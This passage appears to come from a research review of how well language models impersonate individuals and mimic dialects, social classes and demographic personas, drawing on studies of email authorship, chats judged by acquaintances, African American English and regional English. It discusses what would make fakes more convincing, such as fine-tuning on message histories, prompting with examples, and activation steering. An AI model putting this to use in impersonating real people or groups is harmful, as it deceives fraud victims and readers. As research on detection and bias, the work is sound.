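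Giving the models ten writing samples instead of two barely changed the scores. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the imitations worse. For emails, the share of texts for which the software listed the right author fell from 69% to 36%, averaged over three models. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples on a single topic show less of a writer's range.

Zeng and Nini also tested GPT-4o on Enron emails. Their methods rejected most of its imitations, whereas Wang and colleagues' verifiers accepted nearly all of them in their own study. Zeng and Nini's task favoured rejection, while Wang and colleagues' favoured acceptance because the verifiers compared each imitation with a real email that had the same content.

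In Zeng and Nini's test, GPT-4o rewrote another person's email, so the content, and perhaps leftover phrasing, made the result look less like the target's writing. Masking removes most of the content but leaves the other person's sentence structure. A fairer test would have the model write something new that the target could plausibly have written, then compare the result with the target's emails on other subjects.

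### Judges who know the person

Fraud victims seldom have verification software, so their own judgement matters more. Shi and colleagues recruited 114 people to chat for three minutes with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person. The models imitated 12 people, and the program delayed the models' replies to match each person's typing speed. Some opening topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, needed little personal knowledge, while others, such as a favourite holiday, needed a lot.

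The prompted models received an excerpt of 15 to 38 messages and could consult a store of memories drawn from the person's old chats. Judges took GPT-4o for the real person in 5% of chats, OpenAI's o1 in 12.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25%. Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on people's message histories. It had the same kind of memory store and passed as the real person in 44% of chats.

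The real people passed in only 71% of chats with judges who were looking out for a machine. The fine-tuned model passed about 63% as often as the people it imitated.

The prompted models were detectable because their messages were too polished and too enthusiastic. The fine-tuned model had a more natural tone but sometimes changed the subject abruptly. It also had an advantage besides fine-tuning, because it was trained on far more of each person's messages than the short excerpt the other models were given. A version trained on 500 examples passed 25% of the time, no better than Claude.

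The memories improved the model's knowledge but not its style. With them, the judges' average rating of the fine-tuned model rose from 3.5 to 4.2 out of 7 on personal topics but fell from 3.5 to 3.2 on general topics. Shi and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes inserted details from the memories into conversations where they did not belong.

Being close to the person did not reliably help the judges. Even siblings and friends struggled if they rarely texted the person. Judges who frequently texted the person did better, as did those with more experience of AI. A judge who knows the person therefore also needs to know how they write. Most participants were computer science students in their early twenties, so older relatives might be easier to fool.

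Questions about the present, such as what the person thought of the recent Super Bowl halftime show or where they were at that moment, exposed the models. Asking "Are you AI?" did not work, because the models stayed in character. A model with web search could now describe the halftime show, but it would still have to invent what the person had for lunch.

People may accept imitations of themselves. Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, asked 19 Twitter users to rate tweets that four models had written in their style, based on 50 of each user's real tweets. They excluded seven users who failed a check using two of their own tweets. The other 12 chose "probably me" or "definitely me" for 44 of the 60 tweets by Gemini 1.5 Pro, 44 of the 60 by Llama 3.2, 41 by GPT-4o and 39 by DeepSeek-V3.

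GPT-4o scored 68% here and 5% with acquaintances, but the users here knew that AI had written the tweets. They rated how likely they would be to write something similar, so agreeing with the opinion might have been enough for a high rating. The check also removed people who doubted their own tweets but kept anyone who said yes to everything. Davoudi and colleagues didn't include tweets by strangers, which would have shown how readily users accepted other people's tweets.

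Copying may have helped Llama's tweets convince users. In a larger test on 383 other accounts, Davoudi and colleagues measured shared word sequences with a score called BLEU. Llama's tweets scored 0.135 against the tweets in its prompt but only 0.035 against other tweets by the same users. Gemini's two scores were nearly equal, at 0.041 and 0.037, yet users accepted as many of its tweets as Llama's. People can apparently recognise themselves in a tweet that borrows little of their wording.

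The design in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) avoids some of these problems. Judges read a Reddit user's past replies, then see one real and one generated reply and choose the one they think the user wrote. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a tendency to accept every reply as real doesn't improve a judge's score.

### From one person to a group

A model that fails to imitate one person might still pass as one of the millions of people in a demographic group. Suppose a model imitates a particular retired woman in Akron, and its comment has a LUAR distance of 0.37 from her real ones. The imitation has failed, but comments by the retired man next door might be just as far from hers. Claude Opus 4.5's average distance of 0.377 was almost the same as the average distance between two real reviewers.

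However, a text as far from the target's writing as a stranger's does not necessarily resemble a stranger's, because it may be far from everyone's. GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek 3.2 averaged 0.449 and 0.484, further from the target than other reviewers usually were. When Gupta and Ishihara mapped all the texts by similarity, the reviews by GPT 5.2, DeepSeek 3.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and Grok lay largely apart from the human ones. Besides failing to match individuals, these four models did not write like Amazon reviewers in general.

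Gupta and Ishihara trained classifiers to tell apart reviews written by humans and by each of the six models. The classifiers recognised over 95% of the human reviews but less than 74% of Gemini's, which they most often mistook for human writing.

Some of the words that most helped the classifiers may have had little to do with style. The list includes "I've", "don't" and "you're" twice each, probably because the software treated curly and straight apostrophes as different characters.

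The map also suggests that reviews by DeepSeek and Grok varied less than human reviews did. That uniformity could expose a large set of fakes, although maps of this kind can distort how spread out a cluster is.

Success at imitating an individual is better evidence about imitating groups than failure is. A model that convinced the Akron woman's friends would probably also convince strangers that a retired person in Akron had written the comment. But passing as an Amazon reviewer is no evidence that a model can pass as an Akron retiree, because the reviewers have nothing in common except where they post.

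LambdaG could be adapted to test whether a generated comment resembles those of older Akron residents. Its author model would be built from comments by many of these residents, and its comparison model from similar comments by other Americans. A generated comment would pass if its likelihood ratio between the two models fell within the range for genuine comments by residents whose writing was not used to build the author model. The range would have to be wide, because a resident who writes in polished standard English might score no higher than someone from Oregon.

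## African American English: recognising it and producing it

African American English suits a test of group mimicry because linguists have described its grammar in detail, so analysts know which forms to count. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (Wu, Emami and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of speakers at over 30 million. The dialect has its own rules, though many people mistake it for careless standard English. For example, "He be walking to school" means that he regularly walks to school, so a speaker would not say it about one particular morning. An imitator who knows only that the dialect often uses "be" will sometimes put it where no speaker would.

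*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested whether models recognise five of the dialect's grammatical features, and whether they use them when continuing a conversation between its speakers.

| Feature | Example | Standard American equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | he be walking to school | he regularly walks to school |
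| Leaving out a form of "to be" | she fun | she is fun |
| No -s on the verb after "he", "she" or "it" | when he come down here | when he comes down here |
| "Is" or "was" with a plural subject | what they was doing | what they were doing |
| Multiple negation | can't nobody tell you | nobody can tell you |

### Recognising the features

The conversations came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection of more than 220 recorded interviews with speakers born between 1888 and 2005. Because people often shift towards standard English when they talk to a stranger, De Timmerman and colleagues used only the 48 interviews in which an African American interviewer had a close relationship with the interviewee. They drew 100 random segments of five consecutive turns from these interviews, leaving out turns of fewer than five words.

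A linguist marked the five features by hand and found at least one in 63 of the segments. The other 37 had none, so even in relaxed conversation these speakers often went several turns without using any of the five.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran Gemini with and without reasoning, in which the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. For each segment and feature, each model decided five times whether the feature was present, and the researchers used the majority answer.

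The answers were scored with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that the model finds).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Habitual "be" occurred in 12 of the 100 segments, so a program that always answered "yes" would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.12 and an F1 of 0.21.

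Gemini with reasoning averaged an F1 of 0.91 across the five features. Without reasoning it reached 0.69 at best, and GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.65. The weaker setups found most of the real cases but also flagged many false ones. With the study's standard instructions, less than a quarter of the missing -s cases they reported were real.

The 0.91 is slightly inflated. The models had raised too many false alarms with the standard instructions, so the researchers told each model about the problem, had it write better instructions for itself, and tested those on the same 100 segments. With the standard instructions, Gemini with reasoning scored 0.84, still well ahead of the others.

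### Continuing the conversation

In the second task, the models wrote the next turn. They were given the five turns, the next speaker's label and a one-line summary of what that speaker had said. The prompt asked for what the speaker would "most naturally say" and didn't mention dialect. Each setup wrote 50 versions per segment, or 5,000 turns in total. A small classifier that other researchers had trained on CORAAL then checked the models' turns and the 100 real ones for the five features.

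| Writer | Best F1 at recognising features | Turns with at least one feature | Segments where any version had a feature | Similarity of the 50 versions (Self-BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 0.91 | 5.0% | 37 of 100 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 0.69 | 7.1% | 56 of 100 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.65 | 7.5% | 39 of 100 | 0.84 |
| The real speakers | – | 14% | – | – |

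The model that best recognised African American English used it least. De Timmerman and colleagues suggest that this is because training for reasoning relies heavily on mathematics and code, which people usually write about in standard English, but they did not test this explanation. They also did not report a significance test for the difference between 5.0% and 7.1%.

Self-BLEU measures how repetitive a model is. It compares each of the 50 versions with the other 49 and calculates what proportion of its short word sequences also occur in them. A score near 1 means that the versions share nearly all their wording. Some overlap was inevitable because all 50 versions followed the same summary, and no human score is available for comparison because each speaker said the turn only once. Still, the scores suggest that someone who wanted one of these models to impersonate fifty different residents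 would need to vary the prompt.

The human rate of 14% is based on only 100 turns, so the true rate is plausibly anywhere from about 8.5% to 22%. The bottom of that range is barely above GPT-4.1 mini's 7.5%, but the linguist's marks on the 500 earlier turns suggest a higher human rate, between 12.6% and about 21%. At least 63 of those turns have a feature, because 63 segments contain one, and at most 106 do, because the counts for the five features add up to 106.

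The models' rates are less certain than might be expected from 5,000 turns, because many of the features came from a few segments in which 46 to 49 of the 50 versions contained one. Four such segments would add nearly 4 percentage points to a model's rate, so a different random draw of conversations could have changed the results considerably.

Classifier errors matter more when a feature is rare. In the recognition task, the classifier found 70% of the real cases on average. Suppose it also wrongly flags 2% of turns that lack the feature. A measured rate of 14% would then correspond to a true rate of about 18%, and a measured 5% to about 4%, so the real gap would be wider than the measured one. But the classifier learned from CORAAL transcripts and may miss more features in a model's writing than in real speech, which would make the measured gap too wide.

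Gemini's gap may be partly due to its shorter turns, which leave less room for a feature. They averaged 16 to 18 words, while turns in the 48 interviews average about 21, even counting the very short replies that the sampling left out. Length is less likely to explain GPT-4.1 mini's low rate, because its turns averaged 24 words.

The same linguist compared pairs of turns by different models without knowing which model had written them, and preferred GPT-4.1 mini's turn in roughly three quarters of the pairs that included one. The linguist usually preferred the longer turn. Nobody compared the models' turns with the real ones, and no speaker of the dialect judged them, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the turns would have passed as authentic.

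The evidence that these models used less dialect than the speakers is fairly good. But the experiment measured the dialect that models produce without being asked for it. Someone who wanted to deceive readers would ask for the dialect by name, supply examples and discard weak attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini were also their makers' smaller models, released in April 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the limits of the strongest models of December 2026.

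### Why the default is standard English

Other models have a similar default. Wu and colleagues tested six models with downloadable weights and between 14 and 70 billion parameters. They showed each model the first half of a tweet in African American English and two possible endings, one in the dialect and one in standard English. Four of the six chose the standard ending more than half the time, including Microsoft's Phi-4, which did so 60% of the time. A version of DeepSeek-R1 chose each ending about equally often, and Google's Gemma 3 chose the dialect ending 63% of the time.

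These choices depended heavily on where the researchers cut the tweets. Phi-4 chose the dialect ending 40% of the time when they cut each tweet at a change in meaning, and 60% of the time when they cut it at the midpoint. Scores based on the probability each model assigned to the endings were more stable, and they favoured standard English for all six models, including Gemma. But Gemini 3 Flash had written the standard endings, while people had written the tweets. Language models tend to assign high probability to machine-written text, which may account for part of the preference.

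Researchers trace the default to two stages of training. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of documents. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites an analysis of such collections, *Data Caricatures* (2025), which found that African American English made up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Automatic filters for quality and toxicity removed it disproportionately often. According to De Timmerman and colleagues, the same analysis found that much of the remaining text was performance and that ordinary conversation was underrepresented.

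Later in training, developers use a reward model, a program that scores a model's answers to steer it towards those that people are expected to prefer. Haq and Saldías cite a 2025 study by Mire and colleagues in which reward models were about 4% less accurate on average for texts in African American English. The reward models often scored such texts lower than standard ones, even when the user had written in the dialect.

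These two stages probably cause different problems. Reward models could explain why a chatbot that can use the dialect avoids it. Scarce and theatrical training text could explain why the dialect sounds exaggerated when the chatbot does use it. Scarce text isn't necessarily too little to learn from, because even 0.007% of a billion documents is 70,000. Nobody in these studies retrained a model on different data to see whether its dialect improved, so both explanations are plausible but unproven.

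### Asking for the dialect

Early tests suggested that asking a model to match a user's dialect made its replies worse. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 messages in ten varieties of English, including Scottish and Nigerian English. Without an instruction to match the dialect, the model's replies to African American English kept 2 of the 63 dialect features in the messages (3%), compared with 78% for Standard American English.

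The researchers then told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to match the style and tone of each message, and native speakers of each variety rated the replies. Averaged over all ten varieties, they rated GPT-3.5's replies 9% more stereotyping than before. They rated GPT-4's imitations 18% more stereotyping than GPT-3.5's, but also warmer and better at understanding the message. The increase in stereotyping from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was larger for standard American and British English than for the other eight varieties, so GPT-4 may have been exaggerating every style it was told to copy.

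In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) counted features in far more text. They tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 27B, all from 2024, with two prompts. In one, they told the model it was an African American man or woman from a particular city and asked for a life story as told in an interview. In the other, they asked for tweets in African American Vernacular English, another name for the dialect. They compared the results with CORAAL and a collection of real tweets.

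The table shows how often some features occurred per 10,000 sentences.

| Feature | Interviews: people | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 | Tweets: people | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple negation | 515 | 23 | 231 | 250 | 205 | 267 |
| "Ain't" | 85 | 1 | 159 | 242 | 116 | 881 |
| Habitual "be" | 30 | 11 | 14 | 44 | 88 | 4 |
| Leaving out a form of "to be" | 355 | 633 | 291 | 255 | 255 | 254 |

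Naming the dialect seems to have greatly increased GPT-4o mini's use of multiple negation. The model used it less than a twentieth as often as real speakers when the prompt only described the person, but about four fifths as often when the prompt named the dialect. The comparison is imperfect because one test used tweets and the other used life stories. Still, a test that gives a model only a persona may seriously underestimate how much dialect it can produce.

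A model can produce more dialect without producing it accurately. In the tweets, Llama 3 used "ain't" more than three times as often as people did and almost never used habitual "be", while GPT-4o mini used habitual "be" twice as often as people did. Adding all the features together could hide such errors, because overuse of one feature would offset underuse of another.

The models also put features in different places from real speakers. In the interviews, people often left out "is" or "are" after "he", "she" and "they". Dunlap and McCoy found no cases of this in the three models' life stories, although the models left out forms of "to be" after other subjects.

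The figures for leaving out "to be" need particular caution, including the near-perfect match in the tweets. Dunlap and McCoy's detection software classified 96% of the sentences correctly in a small hand-checked sample. An error rate of 4% would mean 400 mistakes in 10,000 sentences, more than the 355 cases the software found in the real interviews.

The content was often more stereotyped than the grammar. Dunlap and McCoy read ten life stories from each model and kept finding absent fathers, poverty and gangs, with basketball or the army as a way out. The same phrases also recurred across stories. The tweets, which covered everyday subjects such as music and sport, had few such problems.

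Neither of Dunlap and McCoy's prompts included examples of real speech. Sandoval and colleagues did include them, and Black American judges rated the model-written text as authentic as transcripts, so examples may matter a great deal. Both experiments used GPT-4o mini and a version of Llama 3. The two results are compatible, because a passage can convince readers without using each feature at the right rate.

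Somebody who can download a model has another option, which requires neither a special prompt nor further training. Wu and colleagues used activation steering, which changes a model's internal calculations while it writes:

1. Run the model on 7,000 tweets in the dialect and on their standard English versions, and record its internal activity each time.
2. Average the difference between the two. This gives a direction that corresponds roughly to "more like the dialect".
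3. Find the four layers of the model that most affect its preference between the two varieties.
4. Add the direction to those layers as the model writes, at a strength chosen in advance.

Three native speakers on the research team compared ordinary and steered continuations of 200 posts without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version a better match for the writer's dialect in 73% of cases and the ordinary version in 10%, and called the rest ties. They flagged 35% of the ordinary continuations as exaggerated, compared with 5% of the steered ones.

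So a model can use too little dialect overall and still overdo it when it does. Steering reduced both problems, which suggests that these models had learned the dialect better than their ordinary writing showed. The judges were the researchers' colleagues and did not compare the continuations with the real endings, so outside readers might be less impressed.

### How speakers of the dialect react

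Speakers of African American English often dislike it when a chatbot uses their dialect. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B rewrite the lines of a chatbot playing roles such as a doctor or a teacher in 100 conversations. The prompts asked for a low, medium or high level of dialect. Twelve university students who regularly spoke African American English rated the results, and they gave the standard English version the best average score on every quality. Ratings generally fell as the dialect became stronger.

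At the highest level, the models relied on respelling words to suggest pronunciation, as in "han'" for "hand", with an average of more than three respellings per reply. Finch and colleagues think these spellings made the dialect seem exaggerated and offensive. The prompt described the speaker as a middle-aged African American woman, but the raters commented that most of the models sounded like a young man. The models had apparently imitated the dialect's most familiar kind of speaker instead of the person described, a mistake that counting grammatical features would not reveal.

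*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) was a larger experiment that measured what people did as well as what they thought. It recruited 498 speakers of African American English to answer hard questions about short videos. Participants could accept suggestions from two chatbots, one using standard English and the other using the dialect. GPT-4 had written the dialect phrases in advance, and the researchers kept only those that at least four out of five checkers recognised as African American English.

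Participants accepted slightly more suggestions from the standard chatbot, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, and trusted it more, by 0.19. Their stated preference for it was stronger, at 0.44. One participant found the dialect chatbot "more fun to interact with", while another wrote that it "sounds like a joke and not natural". Some objected to the idea of a dialect chatbot, especially if the programmers were not Black.

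The participants in both experiments knew they were judging a chatbot, so their low ratings are weak evidence that they would spot an imitation presented as a person's writing. Someone may find it inappropriate for a doctor's chatbot to say "ain't", yet see nothing odd in the same sentence from a stranger online. Basoah and colleagues found that some participants liked the standard chatbot because it sounded the way they expected an AI to sound. To measure deception, researchers would have to mix dialect that models wrote on request with real turns from CORAAL, and ask speakers of the dialect which ones a person had said.

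## Regional English and social class

Spelling and vocabulary show where a writer lives as much as grammar does. Canadians usually write "colour" but "organize", and an Australian may buy petrol at a "servo". Someone imitating a regional persona therefore has to get spelling and vocabulary right, as well as grammatical features like those researchers counted in African American English.

### Telling nine varieties apart

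*DialectLLM*, by researchers at Amazon and the Korean university KAIST, tested whether models can recognise such differences. The researchers produced the same conversations in nine national varieties: American, Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish English. They worked in five steps:

1. Collect possible differences from American English. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 searched the web for differences in vocabulary and spelling. The grammatical ones came from eWAVE, an atlas that records 235 features across 77 varieties of English.
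2. Rate them. Linguists and other native speakers scored each form from 1 (never used) to 4 (required). They also marked whether an AI model should write it.
3. Write conversations between a user and an assistant in American English, each built around a word that varies by country.
4. Convert the conversations. A form rated 2 had a 30% chance of going into a conversation, a form rated 3 had a 60% chance, and a form rated 4 always went in. A language model applied the grammatical rules one at a time, because even strong models tended to drift back to standard grammar.
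5. Check the spelling and vocabulary against the ratings, undoing wrong changes and adding missing ones.

The checks caught errors that an imitator relying on a model could easily make. Models wrongly changed "eggplant" to "aubergine" for Australians and "organize" to "organise" for Canadians. They often used British spelling for Philippine English, which follows American spelling.

The researchers then asked 17 models to name the variety of English in each conversation. All the versions had the same content, so a model couldn't identify Australian English from a mention of Sydney. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, was right about 70% of the time. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, was right about 33% of the time, barely better than answering "British" every time. Always answering "British" would have scored between 26% and 37%, depending on the length of the conversation, because a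 short conversation can be correct in several varieties.

Every model correctly identified less than 40% of the Canadian English conversations. Claude Opus 4.1 identified 33% and labeled 31% American, while the largest Qwen3 model identified 15% and labeled 69% American. Canadian English mixes British and American conventions, so the answer may depend on a few words. A human score on the same conversations would show whether the models are unusually bad at this. The result is also weak evidence about imitation, because an impersonator could be fairly convincing using American English with Canadian spellings.

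In a second test, which came closer to writing, the models read a conversation and picked the reply in the user's variety of English from several candidates. The best models again scored around 70%, but they did not have to write the reply themselves.

Training experiments showed that recognising a variety and choosing a reply in it are partly separate skills. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to choose replies, it also got better at naming the variety, by 16 to 20 percentage points on the shortest conversations, but training it to name the variety made it worse at choosing replies, by about 11 points on average. The result for African American English was similar, in that the model that was best at recognising the dialect also used it the least.

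Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the shortest conversations from about 30% to about 90%. On real texts from the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing from many countries, Qwen3-8B improved only from 39% to 58%. The model probably learned some of the researchers' conversion rules along with the dialects.

### Why a list of dialect features is a poor guide

According to *DialectLLM*, models should not reproduce up to 90% of the grammatical features that eWAVE lists for a dialect. This recommendation is about how an assistant should behave, and real speakers may still use those features. For example, the raters all agreed that people commonly use "like" as a filler and that a model should not. Somebody faking a resident's comments would want to include many of the forms that an assistant should leave out.

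The raters also scored how common each form is among speakers, which matters more for persona mimicry. These scores matched those in the eWAVE atlas for only 34% of features on average, and for 18% in Indian English. The atlas includes forms that are old-fashioned or used in only one district, so a writer who follows it closely will not sound like most people in the country. The raters could be wrong too, especially for Australian English, where the researchers relied on one linguist.

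An earlier system, Trans-EnV, had GPT-4o mini apply the atlas's rules. Its supposedly Australian version of "That sounds like an exciting adventure!" was "That is sounding like a, like, exciting adventure, but!" Some Australians do end sentences with "but", and many use "like" as a filler. The sentence is absurd because it combines so many dialect features at once.

In about 99% of pairs, native speakers judged the user's messages in the newer conversations to be closer to how people in their country talk than those in Trans-EnV's. Beating Trans-EnV is a weak test of realism, and the newer conversations may still overdo the dialect, because each common but optional form had a 60% chance of being included. A conversation where ten such forms could apply will contain six of them on average. One short Australian sample uses "youse" three times.

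### Training models to write dialect

*DiaLLM* tried to train dialect into three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The researchers chose Australian, Indian and Northern British English, and trained in three stages:

1. Continued pretraining on about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from 18 varieties in the International Corpus of English.
2. Fine-tuning on answers that a rule-based program had converted into the target dialect. For comparison, another branch used ordinary standard English answers.
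3. Preference training, by one of three methods. DPO uses pairs of answers and teaches the model to favour the dialect version over the standard one. With GRPO and GSPO, the model writes four answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO adjusts the model token by token, and GSPO treats each answer as a whole.

The score for GRPO and GSPO gave 80% of the weight to dialect and 20% to keeping the meaning. A classifier estimated the probability *p* that an answer contained each of the target dialect's features, of which there were 20 for Australian, 30 for Northern British and 38 for Indian English. The dialect score was

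D = log(1 + p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

The models could improve on benchmarks without writing more dialect. The benchmarks mostly test understanding, such as whether a model can tell if an Indian English text is positive or sarcastic. After continued pretraining and fine-tuning on standard answers, Llama's accuracy at identifying varieties rose from 39% to 59%, but the models' writing contained almost no Indian English markers until they trained on dialect answers. Preference training then visibly changed the writing but hardly changed the benchmark scores.

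The score may explain why the automatic judge rated GRPO's high-scoring answers the least dialectal. For Llama, GRPO raised the average score from 1.54 to 1.60, which, after undoing the logarithm, is an increase from about 3.7 to 3.9 features per answer. Yet when the researchers used a separate program to search for recognisable forms such as "nowt" or "he were", they found at least one in only 38% of Indian, 10% of Northern British and 3% of Australian answers across all the models and methods. For Llama and Qwen, such forms were rarest after GRPO.

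The second program misses some features, so the true shares are higher. Still, the classifier was trained on artificially converted sentences, and GRPO probably rewarded wording that the classifier counted as dialect but a reader would not notice.

Two people familiar with each variety also judged Llama's answers to 25 casual questions. Excluding ties, they found the answers more dialectal after dialect fine-tuning than after standard fine-tuning in 87% of comparisons for Northern British, 84% for Indian and 48% for Australian English. When they compared dialect fine-tuning with GRPO, the answers they picked as more dialectal contained more contractions, such as "don't", but no more dialect features. Informality seems to have made the dialect more believable. By contrast, Qwen trained with GRPO wrote of advice that fitted "me core values", which combines a Northern pronoun with corporate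 language.

The judges often disagreed, and the two Australians agreed hardly more than chance would predict. The researchers also had no answers from real Northerners to the same 25 questions, so nobody can tell whether 10% of answers containing a marker is too few.

### Scoring dialect and fluency separately

A regional imitation can fail because it slips into the standard language, uses another region's dialect or reads badly. A single rating of "how dialectal" a text is cannot distinguish between these failures. Researchers working on Arabic have had to distinguish between them, because Modern Standard Arabic, the language of schools and formal writing, differs greatly from the dialects people speak at home.

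Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2024), in *AL-QASIDA*, tested nine models in eight national varieties. They scored each reply's fidelity with two programs:

fidelity = P(the text is dialect) × P(the text is from the requested country)

Suppose a user asks for Egyptian Arabic. Using invented figures, a good reply might score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, a reply in Syrian dialect 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and one in standard Arabic 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The last two both fail, and the separate probabilities show why. Neighbouring countries share many sentences, so a sentence that is correct in both Syria and Jordan could count as an error. To avoid this, the researchers also calculated a regional score that adds up the probabilities for all the countries in a region.

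Human judges rated fluency separately. Most of the failures were replies in standard Arabic, but when the models did write dialect, their fluency was not noticeably worse. When prompts in English requested a particular dialect, only GPT-4o scored above 13% on fidelity, and only for half of the dialects. One researcher chatted with ChatGPT in Egyptian Arabic for 14 turns before it replied in the dialect. Including examples in the prompt helped. A single quality score could have hidden the fact that the models were able to write dialect but usually didn't. The models date from 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the method is still useful.

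Separate scores for qualities such as dialect and fluency are informative only if judges can tell them apart. In *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM* (2025), native speakers gave a model fine-tuned on Saudi dialect 69% for dialect and 75% for fluency, and gave Llama-3.1-8B 28% and 31%. The two scores were also close for the other two models. The judges may have marked good standard Arabic as unnatural because they expected dialect. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) addressed this by adding a rating for how far each text drifted towards formal standard Arabic to its ratings for authenticity, fluency and coherence. Two annotators per dialect scored every text.

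A test of Northern English could use the same design. Judges would separately rate whether a text was in dialect, whether it sounded Northern rather than Scottish or Australian, and whether it read naturally. They might rate Qwen's "me core values" as Northern dialect but find it unnatural.

### Social class on Reddit and YouTube

Class is harder to study than region because few posts reveal the writer's income. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used topics as a proxy for status. For lower status, they collected Reddit posts from forums such as r/povertyfinance and r/Frugal, and YouTube video blogs about money trouble. For higher status, they chose hobbies that earlier research associates with wealth, such as golf and sailing. To exclude occasional visitors, they kept only Reddit users who had been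 active at least ten times, in at least three of the chosen forums. The final dataset contained 3,677 Reddit posts and 1,094 video transcripts.

This sorting is rough, since someone with a low income may post about golf and a rich person about saving money. The researchers checked it against earlier findings that people with higher incomes write text that is harder to read. The two sets of Reddit posts differed in the expected direction, but only slightly, averaging 7.04 and 7.18 on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which estimates the American school grade needed to understand a text. The topic may also affect the style, because people describing their debts probably write "I" more often than people comparing golf clubs. The study therefore compares two kinds of online community, and how much of the difference between them is due to class is unknown.

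GPT-5, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-30B, all released in 2025, received the first 25 words of each text and wrote the rest. The researchers asked only for a completion in one prompt, also asked the model to match the style in another, and added in a third that the writer was of lower or higher socioeconomic status. They compared the models' endings with the real ones on 94 measures, including word length, pronouns and how concrete the vocabulary was.

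Asking for the same style made little difference. Naming the social class made more of a difference, but often in the wrong way, as these Reddit results show.

| Measure | Real posts | Models told the writer's status |
|---|---|---|
| Word length | Longer words in higher-status posts | All four exaggerated the difference |
| Determiners, such as "the" | More in higher-status posts | Exaggerated the difference |
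| Pronouns, verbs and adverbs | More in lower-status posts | Exaggerated the difference |
| Words that occur only once in a text | More in lower-status posts | Mistral and Qwen reversed the difference |
| Length of post | Longer in lower-status posts | Mistral and Qwen reversed the difference |

The reversals suggest that the models followed a stereotype of educated people as wordy, with a large vocabulary. Some errors were unrelated to class. GPT-5 and Gemma wrote about twice as much as the real users, whichever group they were imitating. All the models repeated words more than people did, whereas Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o repeated them less. But Zeng and Nini cut their texts to equal length, and longer texts usually contain more repetition.

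Bassignana and colleagues also report that models imitate higher-status style better. The evidence for this is thin. In an additional test, they gave Gemma the first 20, 40, 60 or 80 words of each Reddit post and measured its average error as

error = |log(model's rate ÷ human rate)|

The error is 0 when the rates match, and about 0.69 when the model uses a feature twice or half as often as people do. With 80 words of context, Gemma's average error was smaller for the higher-status posts. The researchers tested only Gemma this way and describe the result as preliminary. The exaggeration is better established, because it appeared in all four models for word length.

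### Personas that follow the stereotype

A persona prompt often gives a model only a label, whereas the models in the class experiment had 25 words by a real person to continue. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* tested five open models on 15 groups, combining five racial or ethnic categories with three genders. The researchers asked the models for self-descriptions and social media profiles, then looked for marked words, which occur significantly more often for one group than for a reference group. The reference groups were White people for race and men for gender.

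The most common marked words included "resilience" and "strength" for Black women, "hospitality" and "faith" for Middle Eastern men, "salsa" for Hispanic men, and "beer", "stubble" and "honesty" for White men. Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas had more marked words and less varied descriptions than those of other ethnic groups, and nonbinary personas had the most marked words of any gender.

These comparisons are between texts the models wrote. Real Black women may also mention resilience more often than White men do, so a marked word may reflect a stereotype but does not prove an error. The researchers argue that people's real self-descriptions rarely differ by race or gender alone, but they did not collect any to compare.

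The wording of the prompt made a large difference. The researchers assigned the role by telling the model "You are a Hispanic woman", asking it to think of such a person, or presenting her identity as interview answers. They also varied how they conveyed the identity, using a plain description, a form-like list of categories, or only a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia". Interviews and surnames produced fewer marked words in all five models.

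The effect was most obvious when models switched languages. When prompted in English to think of a Hispanic person, Gemma 3 27B wrote about 70% of its self-descriptions in another language, but it wrote none in another language when the same description came in an interview. Surnames can mislead a model, though. One model described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", a name the researchers had chosen as typical of Black Americans, as a history enthusiast from Paris.

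Larger models did not do better. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma 3 27B had the most marked words and the least varied descriptions, while OLMo-2-7B, one of the smallest, did best. The two larger models also matched real groups of Americans' answers to 100 survey questions less closely than random answers did. In 88% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B gave a single answer a probability above 99.9%. It was good at picking the majority's answer, but a model that always answers "support" when 60% of a group supports a policy does not represent the other 40%.

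### Caricature as a measurable error

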